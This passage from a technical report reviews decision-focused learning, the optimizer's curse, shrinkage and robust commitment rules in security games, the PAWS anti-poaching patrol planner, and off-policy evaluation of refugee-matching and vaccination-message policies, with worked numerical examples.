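With a linear objective, the best decision usually stays the same as the prediction changes, then jumps to a different one. The decision loss therefore has flat regions, where its gradient is zero, separated by sudden jumps. Several recent methods try to make training more stable or its results less risky.

*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss. Adding them works poorly because the prediction gradient is typically 10 to 1,000 times larger and, in one of the paper's test problems, usually points in a conflicting direction. The method instead scales both gradients to the same length and moves in the direction halfway between them. A second version gradually reduces the weight on prediction, much as Wang, Perrault and colleagues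 did with the two-stage loss in network games.

The table shows regret as a share of the worst possible regret, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for the version with constant weights.

| Problem | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Best other combination | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing items of equal weight | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Choosing items of different weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.201 |
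| Advertising budget | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Advertising budget, 500 irrelevant predictions added | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 |
| Investment portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 |

The method's largest gain over the other combinations, from 0.387 to 0.278, is in the harder advertising problem. Jeon and colleagues label the spread of their results as standard errors, but one is 0.318, which is too large to be the standard error of ten results between 0 and 1. If the figures are standard deviations, the gain is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. In the other four problems, the method is close to the best alternative.

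**Training through a robust decision.** Tan and colleagues change the optimizer as well as the training. Their optimizer assumes that the true costs may differ from the predicted costs ŷ by up to a fixed distance, and prepares for the worst case. This is equivalent to choosing the decision z that minimizes

ŷ · z + (γ/2)‖z‖²

where a larger γ means more caution. The penalty favors spreading the decision out. Suppose a shipper can divide a load between two routes with predicted costs of 10.0 and 10.2. An ordinary optimizer sends everything by the first route, and would move it all to the second if the predictions were swapped. With γ = 1, the robust optimizer sends 60% by the first route, and 40% if they were swapped.

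A leader could also train a model in the usual way and add the caution afterward, but the model would then be trained for a different decision rule from the one the leader uses. Tan and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated shipping problems with 100 routes, where the true costs were nonlinear and the model was linear. Their method, which included the caution in training, had the lowest median decision loss with 80 to 140 training records and roughly matched the best method at 160. Its advantage was largest with the fewest records, even though it predicted costs less accurately than the method that added caution afterward.

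The method also illustrates the problem with promised values. In its standard form, under some technical conditions, the ideal model for its training loss predicts exactly twice the true average cost, but its decisions are still the best possible if γ is small enough.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) minimize the average regret over the worst cases, for example the worst 10%, instead of over all cases. They do this by giving more weight to high-loss cases during training. The trained model still makes single predictions and works with an ordinary optimizer, so decisions take no longer to compute. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* reports that the method substantially reduced the worst regrets on item selection, portfolio, routing and scheduling problems when some options had much more extreme outcomes than others, and that it performed no worse in standard settings.

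Minimizing the worst regrets is different from minimizing the worst outcomes. In one example, route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B usually takes 40 minutes, but one time in ten a tunnel is open and it takes 5. Choosing A leads to 25 minutes of regret when the tunnel is open, while choosing B never leads to more than 10. Minimizing the worst regrets therefore means choosing B, even though it is slower on average (36.5 minutes) and its slowest trip is longer than A's.

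### When the follower reacts to the decision

None of these three teams tested its method with a follower who reacts to the commitment. In their problems, choosing a route does not change the travel times, and buying a share does not change its return.

This makes regret easy to calculate during training, but attack records do not show what other patrol plans would have lost. Liu mentions decision-dependent costs only in a remark about how to write the training loss. The tutorial also lists offline policy evaluation, estimating a policy's value from data collected under a different policy, as a problem largely unexplored in decision-focused learning. A defender has to solve that problem before training for payoff.

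Judging by how they work, the three methods would probably help less when the follower reacts. A prediction gradient contains information only about commitments in the data. Every value of the deterrence weight w fits the ranger's records equally well, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and cannot correct a wrong value.

Robust decisions make the leader's choice change smoothly, but the follower's response can still jump. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the defender's commitment p equaled the estimate of the attacker's value for target A, so it already changed smoothly. The loss jumped because the attacker switched targets. Adding the penalty of Tan and colleagues to the defender's promised loss would not change p for any γ up to 100, so a defender who estimates the value at 0.55 would still choose p = 0.55 and lose 4.50.

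Giving more weight to high regrets could worsen the selection for error. The defender has to estimate the losses of both a plan and the best alternative, often from a handful of attacks. The games with the highest estimated regret will include many in which those few attacks were misleading, and training would give these games the most weight.

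## Commitment rules that allow for the model's uncertainty

A leader can also change the rule for choosing a commitment without changing the behavior model. The usual rule picks the commitment with the highest estimated value, regardless of how uncertain each estimate is. To account for uncertainty, the leader can shrink uncertain estimates toward a typical value, average each commitment's value over many possible followers, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, or choose the commitment that does best against the worst plausible follower.

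### Shrinking the estimates

The Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed has a simple formula if the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V(i) has a normal error with variance sᵢ². After seeing the estimate, the leader's best guess of the true value is the posterior mean:

kᵢV(i) + (1 − kᵢ)m, where kᵢ = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

As an estimate gets noisier, kᵢ falls from near 1, where the estimate hardly moves, to near 0, where it moves most of the way to m.

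*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives short proofs that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the curse if the prior (the distribution the leader assumed beforehand) is correct. The posterior mean is an option's average true value given all the estimates, and the leader chooses using only those estimates, so the chosen option is worth its posterior mean on average. This choice is also at least as good, on average, as picking the highest raw estimate, because no other option has a higher posterior mean.

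If every estimate is equally uncertain and the prior is the same for all options, shrinkage corrects the estimated value of the chosen option but doesn't change which option is chosen. Take three options whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average. Here k is 1/2 for every option, so shrinkage halves all three estimates. This lowers the average of the highest estimate to 0.60 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

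The choice can change when the uncertainty differs. Suppose a park service expects a typical patrol plan to save 5 animals a season, with a standard deviation of 2, and compares two plans:

| Plan | Estimated animals saved | Standard error | k | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated patrols | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Spread-out patrols | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.4 |

The concentrated plan has the higher estimate, but most of its lead is probably noise.

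In practice, shrinkage can leave the choice almost unchanged. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) estimated how much each of 172 elementary school-grades (one grade at one school) in a North Carolina district raises test scores. They used empirical Bayes, setting the prior mean m to the mean of the estimates and the prior variance τ² to the variance of the estimates minus their average squared standard error. Shrinkage cut the mean squared error by an estimated 24%. But it changed only 3 of the 86 picks when they selected the best and worst quarters (43 school-grades each), because most of the standard errors were similar.

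A leader can't simply apply empirical Bayes to a thousand patrol plans scored by one behavior model. The method needs errors that are not too correlated, and these plans' scores share the model's errors. If the model overestimates deterrence, the average predicted value may be too high, and shrinking estimates toward it would not correct the bias. The leader needs a prior from another source, such as the results of past plans in similar parks.

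Shrinkage also makes the estimate worse for a true outlier, which Hull and Kolesár define as an option more than √(2 + s²/τ²) standard deviations from the mean, or about 1.7 if s and τ are equal. The basic formula assumes that an option's true value is unrelated to its standard error. If the extreme options are the noisiest, choosing by raw estimates can work better. A leader may well be in this position, since the commitments least like those in the data have the most uncertain values and may include both the best and the worst.

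In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) handle outliers in product experiments at Meta by increasing the prior variance for options with extreme estimates. If the prior mean m is 0 and the prior and the estimation error both have a standard deviation of 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 2 into 1 and an estimate of 10 into 5. Their method gives about 1.1 and 9.6.

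This makes sense for randomized experiments, where an estimate ten standard errors from zero almost certainly reflects a real effect. It would be risky with a behavior model because a wrong assumption can produce extreme predictions, as it did for the ranger who assumed that patrols attract poachers.

Mudd and colleagues explain when a correct posterior needs a further correction for selection. A company doesn't need one when it launches the most promising of many different changes, but it does when it tests a single change many times and counts only the successful tests. A leader who fits several models to the same records and reports the most favorable promised value is closer to the second case.

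### Averaging over possible followers

The leader can instead represent its uncertainty about the follower with a posterior distribution over behavior models, which gives each model a probability based on the records and prior knowledge. For each commitment x, the leader averages its payoff over the models, weighted by these probabilities, and then chooses the x with the highest average.

This average is the posterior mean of the commitment's payoff, so the proof of zero expected disappointment applies here. The rule also handles correlated errors without a separate correction, because each possible follower affects the payoffs of all commitments.

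The two-target guard game shows how allowing for uncertainty differs from using a single best guess. When the attacker's true value was 0.60, a defender who set the coverage p of target A equal to an estimate of 0.55 or 0.65 lost 2.90 on average. Now suppose the defender knows the estimate is off by 0.05 and considers both directions equally likely.

- With an estimate of 0.55, the true value could be 0.50 or 0.60. Setting p = 0.55 would lose 1.10 or 4.50, an average of 2.80. Setting p = 0.60 loses 1.20 in both cases, so the defender chooses that.
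- With an estimate of 0.65, the true value could be 0.60 or 0.70. By the same reasoning, the defender chooses p = 0.70 and loses 1.40.

The average realized loss is therefore 1.30, close to the optimum of 1.20 and equal to the average predicted loss. The defender has no better data than before; the only change is that it now takes into account that guarding A too little increases its loss far more than guarding it too much.

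A defender who minimizes the average loss can still accept a small chance of a large one. Suppose the defender is 95% sure that the attacker's value for A is 0.60 and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 0.75. Setting p = 0.60 loses 1.20 if the value is 0.60 and 4.00 if it is 0.75, for an average of 1.34, while p = 0.75 loses 1.50 in either case. The defender therefore chooses p = 0.60, and would switch to 0.75 only if the chance of the higher value were above about 11%. A defender who could not survive a loss of 4.00 would need a more cautious rule.

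### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A simpler way to be cautious is to lower each promised value according to its standard error. If M(x) is the promised value of commitment x and S(x) is its standard error, the leader chooses x to maximize

M(x) − κS(x)

where a larger κ means more caution. This quantity is a lower confidence bound. With κ = 1, the two patrol plans in the table above score 6 and 7, so the spread-out plan wins again.

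The rule has a guarantee if κ is large enough that every promised value is within κS(x) of the realized value. Let x* be the truly best commitment.

1. The realized value of the chosen commitment is at least its lower bound.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the lower bound of x*, because the leader chose the highest one.
3. The lower bound of x* is at most 2κS(x*) below the value of x*.

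Regret is therefore at most 2κS(x*). Without the penalty, the bound would be κS(x*) plus κ times the standard error of the chosen commitment. That standard error could be very large if the leader chose a commitment unlike any in the data. Sinha and colleagues' theorem required data near both the best commitment and the chosen one. The penalty removes the need for data near the chosen commitment, but a leader with no data near the best commitment may still miss it.

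The guarantee fails if the standard errors are too small. If the ranger with the even split assumes a fixed deterrence weight w, enough recorded attacks will make the computed payoff of every plan look very precise, even if w is wrong. The standard error has to include the uncertainty about w, which the records can't reduce.

In the long term, a leader who avoids uncertain commitments also learns nothing new about them, so those commitments stay uncertain even if one of them is the best.

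### Preparing for the worst plausible follower

Worst-case rules don't need probabilities. The leader lists the followers it considers plausible, finds each commitment's lowest payoff against any of them, and picks the commitment with the highest one. If the list includes every possible behavior, the result is the maximin strategy. A shorter list usually allows a higher guaranteed payoff, but the guarantee covers fewer followers.

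Gan and colleagues limit how large the follower's mistakes can be. In their robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower may choose any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below that of its best action. The leader commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff when the follower chooses whichever of these actions is worst for the leader. As δ grows, the leader's guaranteed payoff falls or stays the same, but it never drops below the leader's maximin value.

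How much this protection lowers the leader's payoff depends on the inducibility gap, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. Gan and colleagues prove that if the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, robustness lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ.

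Their proof also shows how to build in a safety margin. Suppose the usual best commitment leads the follower to choose action j. The leader mixes this commitment with a second strategy, weighted δ/Δ, that makes j better for the follower than every other action by Δ. The follower then prefers j by at least δ, so mistakes smaller than δ don't change its choice.

In the guard game, the usual commitment is p = 0.6, which leads the attacker to choose target B. The strategy that makes B most attractive is to guard A all the time, and B is then better than A by 0.4. The recipe gives

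(1 − δ/0.4) × 0.6 + (δ/0.4) × 1 = 0.6 + δ

so the margin is simply δ. The same is true when the defender starts from an estimate instead of the true value. The table shows the average realized loss for different margins, with the two equally likely estimates of 0.55 and 0.65:

| Margin added | Coverage of A | Average realized loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 or 0.65 | 2.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.59 or 0.69 | 2.74 |
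| 0.06 | 0.61 or 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 or 0.75 | 1.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 or 0.85 | 1.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.90 or 1.00 | 1.90 |

The loss drops sharply once the margin exceeds the error of 0.05. After that, every extra 0.05 adds 0.10 to the loss, because the guard leaves B exposed unnecessarily. The margin also has a natural upper limit, because the maximin strategy, p = 5/6, loses 1.67 whichever target the attacker chooses. A defender with a margin of 0.35 loses more than that and would have done better without a behavior model. Gan and colleagues' rule avoids this because it never guarantees less than maximin.

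Gan and colleagues construct a larger game in which both the usual commitment and the maximin strategy fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range. They also prove that even closely approximating the robust commitment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every large game. The running time of their exact method can double with each additional follower action. *Pure or Unstable* nevertheless points to robust rules of this kind for leaders whose best commitment involves randomizing.

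*Monotonic Maximin* instead defines the list of followers as everyone who chooses a better option at least as often as a worse one, however large their mistakes. In computer experiments, the resulting commitments performed better against such followers than maximin or quantal-response strategies did. The rule was designed for these followers, so this result is expected and is little evidence of how the commitments would perform against real ones.

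Worst-case rules can give too much weight to followers against whom every commitment does badly, so security-game researchers have also used minimax regret. A commitment's regret against a follower is how much worse it does than the best commitment against that follower. The leader chooses the commitment whose largest regret across all plausible followers is smallest.

### When the records can't identify the follower

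The ranger example shows how much these rules depend on which followers the leader considers. The records come only from an even split, so deterrence weights of −10, −2 and +3 fit them equally well. The true weight is −10, and the best plan loses 3.24. The table shows what each rule recommends and what the ranger would actually lose. The averaging and penalty rules treat the listed weights as equally likely, and the penalty is one standard deviation of the loss across them.

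| Rule | All three weights: p | Realized loss | Without +3: p | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.67 | 3.34 |
| Average with penalty | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Worst case | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Minimax regret | 0.88 | 4.42 | 0.69 | 3.41 |

Averaging does as badly as trusting the worst model. If the weight were +3, meaning that patrols attract poachers, guarding the waterhole permanently would almost eliminate the losses, and in the average this imagined benefit outweighs the harm under the other two weights. Minimax regret also does worse than the even split, which loses 4.33, because it counts missing such a good outcome as a large regret. Both rules do well once the leader excludes the +3 weight, but the reason for excluding it has to come from outside the records.

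The two cautious rules choose p = 2/3, where the expected loss is 3.33 wherever the poachers go. Caution adds only 0.09 to the expected loss here, but it can add much more in other games. In the four-target game at the start of this report, the maximin strategy keeps one guard permanently at target 4 and guarantees only −2.00, whereas a defender who correctly expected an exact best responder could get about −0.50.

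### Robust rules against human players

Two groups of experiments tested whether a defender does better with a robust rule or a behavior model, and reached opposite conclusions. Both used the online game with eight gates and three guards.

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced a rule called MATCH. It assumes that the attacker will probably choose its best target, but if the attacker chooses another, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times what the attacker gives up by switching. Setting β to zero gives the maximin guarantee, and a very large β gives the usual Stackelberg commitment.

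In the guard game, with the attacker's payoffs multiplied by 10 to match the scale of the defender's, β = 1 gives p ≈ 0.73, and the defender loses 1.45 if the attacker chooses B. If the attacker switched to A, it would give up 1.27 and the defender would lose 1.27 more.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH, with β = 1, to a strategy optimized against a quantal response model with λ = 0.75. They later repeated part of the comparison with a new λ for each game. Across all their experiments, 363 people played 8,823 games. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues compared MATCH to strategies optimized against SUQR. Their 547 participants played 11,102 games. The table counts the sets of payoffs for which one strategy earned the defender significantly more than the other (at the 5% level).

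| Model used against MATCH | Players and game | MATCH better | No clear difference | Model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | Online workers, 8 targets | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| Quantal response, λ refitted | Online workers, 8 targets | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| SUQR | Online workers, 8 targets | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| SUQR | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| SUQR | Online workers, 24 targets | 3 | 11 | 8 |
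| SUQR, weights refitted | Online workers, 24 targets | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Quantal response probably lost because it described the players badly. Its predictions failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100 sets of payoffs in the first row, and 40 of MATCH's 42 wins were among those 83. In the other 17, MATCH won twice and quantal response three times, so on these numbers a decent model did about as well as MATCH. Pita and colleagues nonetheless conclude that even a decent model may not be enough.

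Pita and colleagues chose the 15 sets of payoffs in the second row from the 42 that MATCH had already won. Some of those wins were probably partly luck, so MATCH would probably win fewer in a repeat even without refitting. Still, MATCH won 8 and lost none against a model fitted separately to each game. The fitted values of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that a value learned in one game may not carry over to another.

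Most of SUQR's gain over the original MATCH seems to have come from a better description of how people choose, which a robust rule can use too. Nguyen and colleagues also built an improved MATCH, which measures the attacker's sacrifice by SUQR's score instead of expected payoff and uses SUQR to choose β. SUQR optimization beat this version in only 5 of the 22 sets of payoffs and lost in 3.

SUQR's advantage over MATCH was also smallest against the 27 intelligence experts, who are probably the closest of these players to real attackers. Nguyen and colleagues had no earlier data on the experts and used weights learned from online workers. SUQR still earned more than a strategy that assumed a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant in 19 of them. Even the experts made enough mistakes that planning for those mistakes improved the defender's results.

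Nguyen and colleagues fitted SUQR to games with varied payoffs and coverage, which are favorable conditions for a model. In the poaching game of Kar and colleagues, the first training data came from a single maximin strategy, and SUQR at first did much worse than maximin. Together, the experiments support using a behavior model when the data cover commitments like the one the leader will choose, and a robust rule otherwise.

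### Uncertainty in anti-poaching patrols

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, predicts poaching and plans ranger patrols. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) added an uncertainty penalty to PAWS and tested its predictions in two parks.

The PAWS system divides a park into cells of one square kilometer and learns from records of where rangers patrolled and what they found. A cell with no recorded poaching may still contain hidden snares, especially if rangers rarely visited it. PAWS therefore trains several models, each with a different threshold for patrol effort, and each model leaves out records of no poaching where the effort was below its threshold.

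Xu and colleagues used Gaussian processes for these models. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and gives each prediction a variance that is larger where similar records are few. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, the variance was highest in the southeast, where rangers had seldom patrolled. It also rose for predictions about heavy patrolling, which was rare in the records. A group of decision trees can produce a variance too, but in one comparison that variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the prediction itself, compared with −0.20 for Gaussian processes, so it added almost no information.

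The patrol planner gives each cell v the score

U(c) = g(c) − β g(c) ν(c)

where c is the patrol effort in the cell, g(c) is the predicted probability that rangers will detect poaching there, and ν(c) is the variance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The setting β, also between 0 and 1, controls the caution. The planner then looks for routes from a patrol post and back that maximize the total score. Each cell has its own poacher in this model, so guarding one cell never sends poachers to another.

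Xu and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. They computed this figure with the model rather than measuring it in the field. They planned patrols with and without a penalty for uncertainty, scored both plans with the penalized formula, and took the ratio. The plan made with the penalty maximizes that formula, so, apart from approximation errors, it can't score lower than the other plan.

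The ratio doesn't measure detected snares either, as an example with two cells shows. Suppose rangers can visit only one of them:

| Cell | Predicted detection g | Uncertainty ν | Penalized score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Familiar | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The planner chooses the remote cell without the penalty and the familiar cell with it. The familiar cell's penalized score is three times the remote cell's, a gain of 200%, although the model predicts a third fewer detections there. The cautious plan may still be better in reality if the model's high predictions for remote cells tend to be wrong, but we can't tell that from the ratio.

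Xu and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for the ratio. If it is close to 1, reducing the uncertainty would hardly change the plan. If it is large, the plan depends heavily on poorly known areas, and collecting data there could be worthwhile.

The field tests in Murchison Falls and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary checked the risk predictions. Xu and colleagues selected areas with little past patrolling and sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk. They asked rangers to patrol these areas without telling them the predicted risk levels. The table shows the number of patrolled cells where rangers found poaching.

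| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The Cambodian results are stronger evidence than the Ugandan ones. In the first Cambodian test, rangers patrolled all three risk groups about equally and found poaching mostly where the model predicted it. In the first Ugandan test, rangers covered about 4.0 kilometers per high-risk cell and only 1.3 per low-risk cell, and rangers find more snares when they patrol more. Per kilometer patrolled, they found poaching in about half as many high-risk cells as low-risk ones. In the second Ugandan test, the rate per kilometer was about four times as high in high-risk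 areas as in low-risk areas, but about the same as in medium-risk areas.

Rangers at Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. There was no comparison group, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing field results with historical averages, since staffing and other conditions change. The number of rangers there had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018.

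None of the four tests compared patrols planned with the uncertainty penalty to patrols planned without it. The Ugandan tests used decision trees instead of Gaussian processes. The Cambodian tests used Gaussian processes, but Xu and colleagues selected blocks by predicted risk and the park manager's criteria, not by the penalized score, and gave rangers the locations to visit.

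## Testing a commitment without trusting the model that chose it

Cautious rules limit the damage that a wrong behavior model can do, but the leader still has to find out what the chosen commitment is worth. The easiest way is model-based evaluation, which calculates the commitment's payoff with the model used to choose it or a similar one. Examples include the promised value, which is the simplest case, and the 30% gain that Xu and colleagues calculated for anti-poaching patrols.

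### How common model-based evaluation is

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys ten years of papers in *Management Science* that fit a model to data, use it to optimize a decision and report an improvement. It uses "winner's curse" for what this report calls the optimizer's curse. Of the 55 papers it found, all but two relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the optimization.

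Many of the papers did not defend the practice. Those that did gave reasons of four kinds:

- The model is accurate and well calibrated, and refitting it on other samples gives similar results.
- The past decisions were random, so the people who received each treatment were comparable.
- The model class is rich enough to include the truth.
- One part of the data trained the model that chose the decision, and a separate part trained the model that scored it (sample splitting).

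Sample splitting would work if the scoring model's predictions were unbiased for every decision, because the chance errors in one part of the data are unrelated to those in the other. But if both models have the same bias, the scoring model repeats the first model's error. The overestimate is then the scoring model's average error over the decisions the new policy makes, which can be large even when the model's average error over past decisions is low. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples of this.

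### A wrong model that fits well

In the first example, the decision is a number t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data from past decisions spread evenly over the whole range, and fits a straight line through the origin.

Suppose the peak is 100, at t = 0.99. The best-fitting line has a slope of 99.5, explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, and has a typical error of about 6 points. The line always rises, so the analyst chooses t = 1 and expects 99.5, but gets 0. Splitting the data does not help because every large sample gives the same line. This example has every defense except a correct model class.

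Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice, but argue that problems with many variables can have similar errors elsewhere. In a security game, however, a sudden drop is quite plausible, as the earlier two-target game showed.

### A penalty that creates false differences

In the second example, the model class is correct and the error comes from regularization, which penalizes large coefficients so that a model does not fit noise. An agency assigns refugees to town A or town B at random, but sends nearly all of them to B. Each refugee has a score x that averages zero, and the outcome is bx plus noise in both towns, so the choice of town makes no difference.

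The model has one coefficient for x and another for x in town B only. Since almost everyone is in B, the data show that the two coefficients add up to about b but contain little information about how b is divided between them. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smaller for b/2 and b/2 than for the true values of b and 0. The model therefore predicts an outcome of bx in town B but only bx/2 in town A.

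If b is 10, a refugee with x = −1 has an expected outcome of −10 in either town. The model predicts −5 in town A, so the agency sends everyone with a negative x there. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average prediction for the chosen assignments is too high by b/(2√(2π)), or about 2 points. Regret is zero because every assignment is equally good.

Bastani and colleagues prove that most of this false gain can remain even as the prediction error becomes arbitrarily small and the fitted model becomes almost identical from sample to sample. In their proof, the share of refugees sent to A shrinks as the data grow. If that share were fixed, enough data would remove the bias.

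The same thing could happen to the ranger whose even split provides no information about the deterrence weight w. A penalty on w would set it to zero, which amounts to assuming that poachers ignore patrols. The fitted model would then favor guarding the waterhole all the time and predict a loss of 1.34, but the actual loss would be 5.00. A second model, fitted with the same penalty to other years under the even split, would support the first model's prediction.

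### Gains where none were possible

Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee resettlement in the United States, where agencies assign refugees to locations with limited places. Earlier studies had estimated that an algorithm could raise employment by 22–75%. The simulation used 43 locations and matched published statistics on refugees' ages, nationalities and education. A refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Since every location filled up, a new assignment could change who got the good locations but not how many people found work.

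In one simulation study, researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the assignment of another 1,000, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Using gradient-boosted decision trees, the method from the original 2018 study, they estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. The other two model types, penalized logistic regression and random forest, had smaller biases in this setup but larger ones in others.

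Scoring the assignment with models trained on resampled data reduced the bias of the boosted trees but not that of the logistic regression, so it is not a reliable fix. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce a large estimated gain whether or not there is a real one. Bastani and colleagues stress that this does not show that the real assignments are useless.

### Counting only the decisions that match

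Model-free evaluation uses recorded outcomes instead of predicted ones. The standard method is inverse probability weighting (IPW), also called inverse propensity weighting. It includes only people whose past treatment matches what the new policy would give them, and divides each person's outcome by their probability of receiving that treatment.

Suppose an agency assigned 100 refugees at random, each with an 80% chance of going to town A and a 20% chance of going to town B. Half of the refugees speak English. A new policy would send English speakers to A and everyone else to B.

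| Group | New policy | Already sent there | Found work | Divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 English speakers | Town A | 40 | 20 | 20 / 0.8 = 25 |
| 50 others | Town B | 10 | 4 | 4 / 0.2 = 20 |

The estimate is that 45 of the 100 would find work. Each person in the second row counts as five, so if one more of those ten had found work, the estimate would be five higher. This is why IPW often has high variance. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where a new policy would send them, and each would count 43 times.

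IPW is unbiased if the agency knows the treatment probabilities, every treatment in the new policy had some chance of occurring, and the data used to test the policy were not used to choose it. One person's treatment also must not affect another's outcome.

Augmented IPW uses a model to reduce the variance. It starts from the model's predictions, then adds the weighted prediction errors for the people who match. If a model predicted that 60% of each group would find work, the initial estimate would be 60. The 40 matching English speakers had 4 fewer jobs than predicted and the 10 others had 2 fewer, so the correction is −4/0.8 − 2/0.2 = −15, which brings the estimate back to 45. When the probabilities are known, a bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

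### The reply with real refugee data

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the original refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. In response, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the algorithm on real assignments by a large American agency, which had placed refugees nearly at random. The table shows three of the paper's ten analyses. Gains in employment are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

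| Data | Actual employment | Model-based gain | IPW gain | Augmented IPW gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and models | 33.7% | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 33.7% | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Arrivals in 2016, newer models | 34.2% | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Pooling treats all locations that received under 1% of refugees as one, which avoids the largest weights.

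The model-based gains do not look inflated. The IPW estimate was higher than the model-based one in six of the ten analyses, although the analyses share much of their data. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization made their models understate the differences between locations, the opposite of its effect in the two-town example.

This answers the criticism for refugee matching, where the gains are probably real. Their size is uncertain, since four of the ten IPW intervals include zero and most include both a gain close to zero and one twice the estimate. The reply does not justify model-based evaluation in other settings, because showing that the bias was small here required a model-free check.

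Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data". There are enough records to fit a model that looks reliable, but too few for a precise model-free test. A leader may then have to choose between a precise estimate with an unknown bias and an unbiased one that is too noisy to be conclusive.

### Choosing a policy that can pass the test

One response is to choose a policy whose benefit will be easier to verify. This is the aim of an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). It considers two goals at once, the expected improvement over the current policy and the expected z-score:

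z = estimated improvement / standard error of the estimate

The method calculates the policies that cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on the other. Nearly all of these policies keep some randomness. For example, if a group's outcomes are very noisy, the method leaves that group's treatment close to the original random assignment, so the noise hardly affects the comparison.

Bastani and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model trained on 70% of the patients predicted that sending everyone their best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The IPW estimate from the other 203,429 patients was a 3.5% increase, which was not statistically significant. Only about 4.5% of those patients had received the message the model recommended for them.

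The new method found a policy with about the same estimated increase in vaccinations, 3.5%, but this time the increase was significant at the 5% level. A more cautious policy had half the estimated increase and was significant at the 1% level. The method's own predictions were still far too high, so the separate test remained necessary. The two policies also seem to have been chosen based on their test results, which would make them look somewhat more significant than they are.

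### Reweighting fails when the follower reacts

All these methods assume that people do not change their behavior because of the policy. A follower who has seen the commitment does.

The ranger's records might seem ideal for IPW because a coin toss sent the ranger to the waterhole or the ridge each day, so each choice had a known probability of 0.5. To estimate the loss from spending 80% of the time at the waterhole, an analyst could multiply the losses on waterhole days by 0.8/0.5 and those on ridge days by 0.2/0.5. The table compares such estimates with the realized losses when w is −10.

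| Share of time at the waterhole | Loss estimated by IPW | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 0.6 | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| 0.8 | 2.54 | 3.99 |
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 5.00 |

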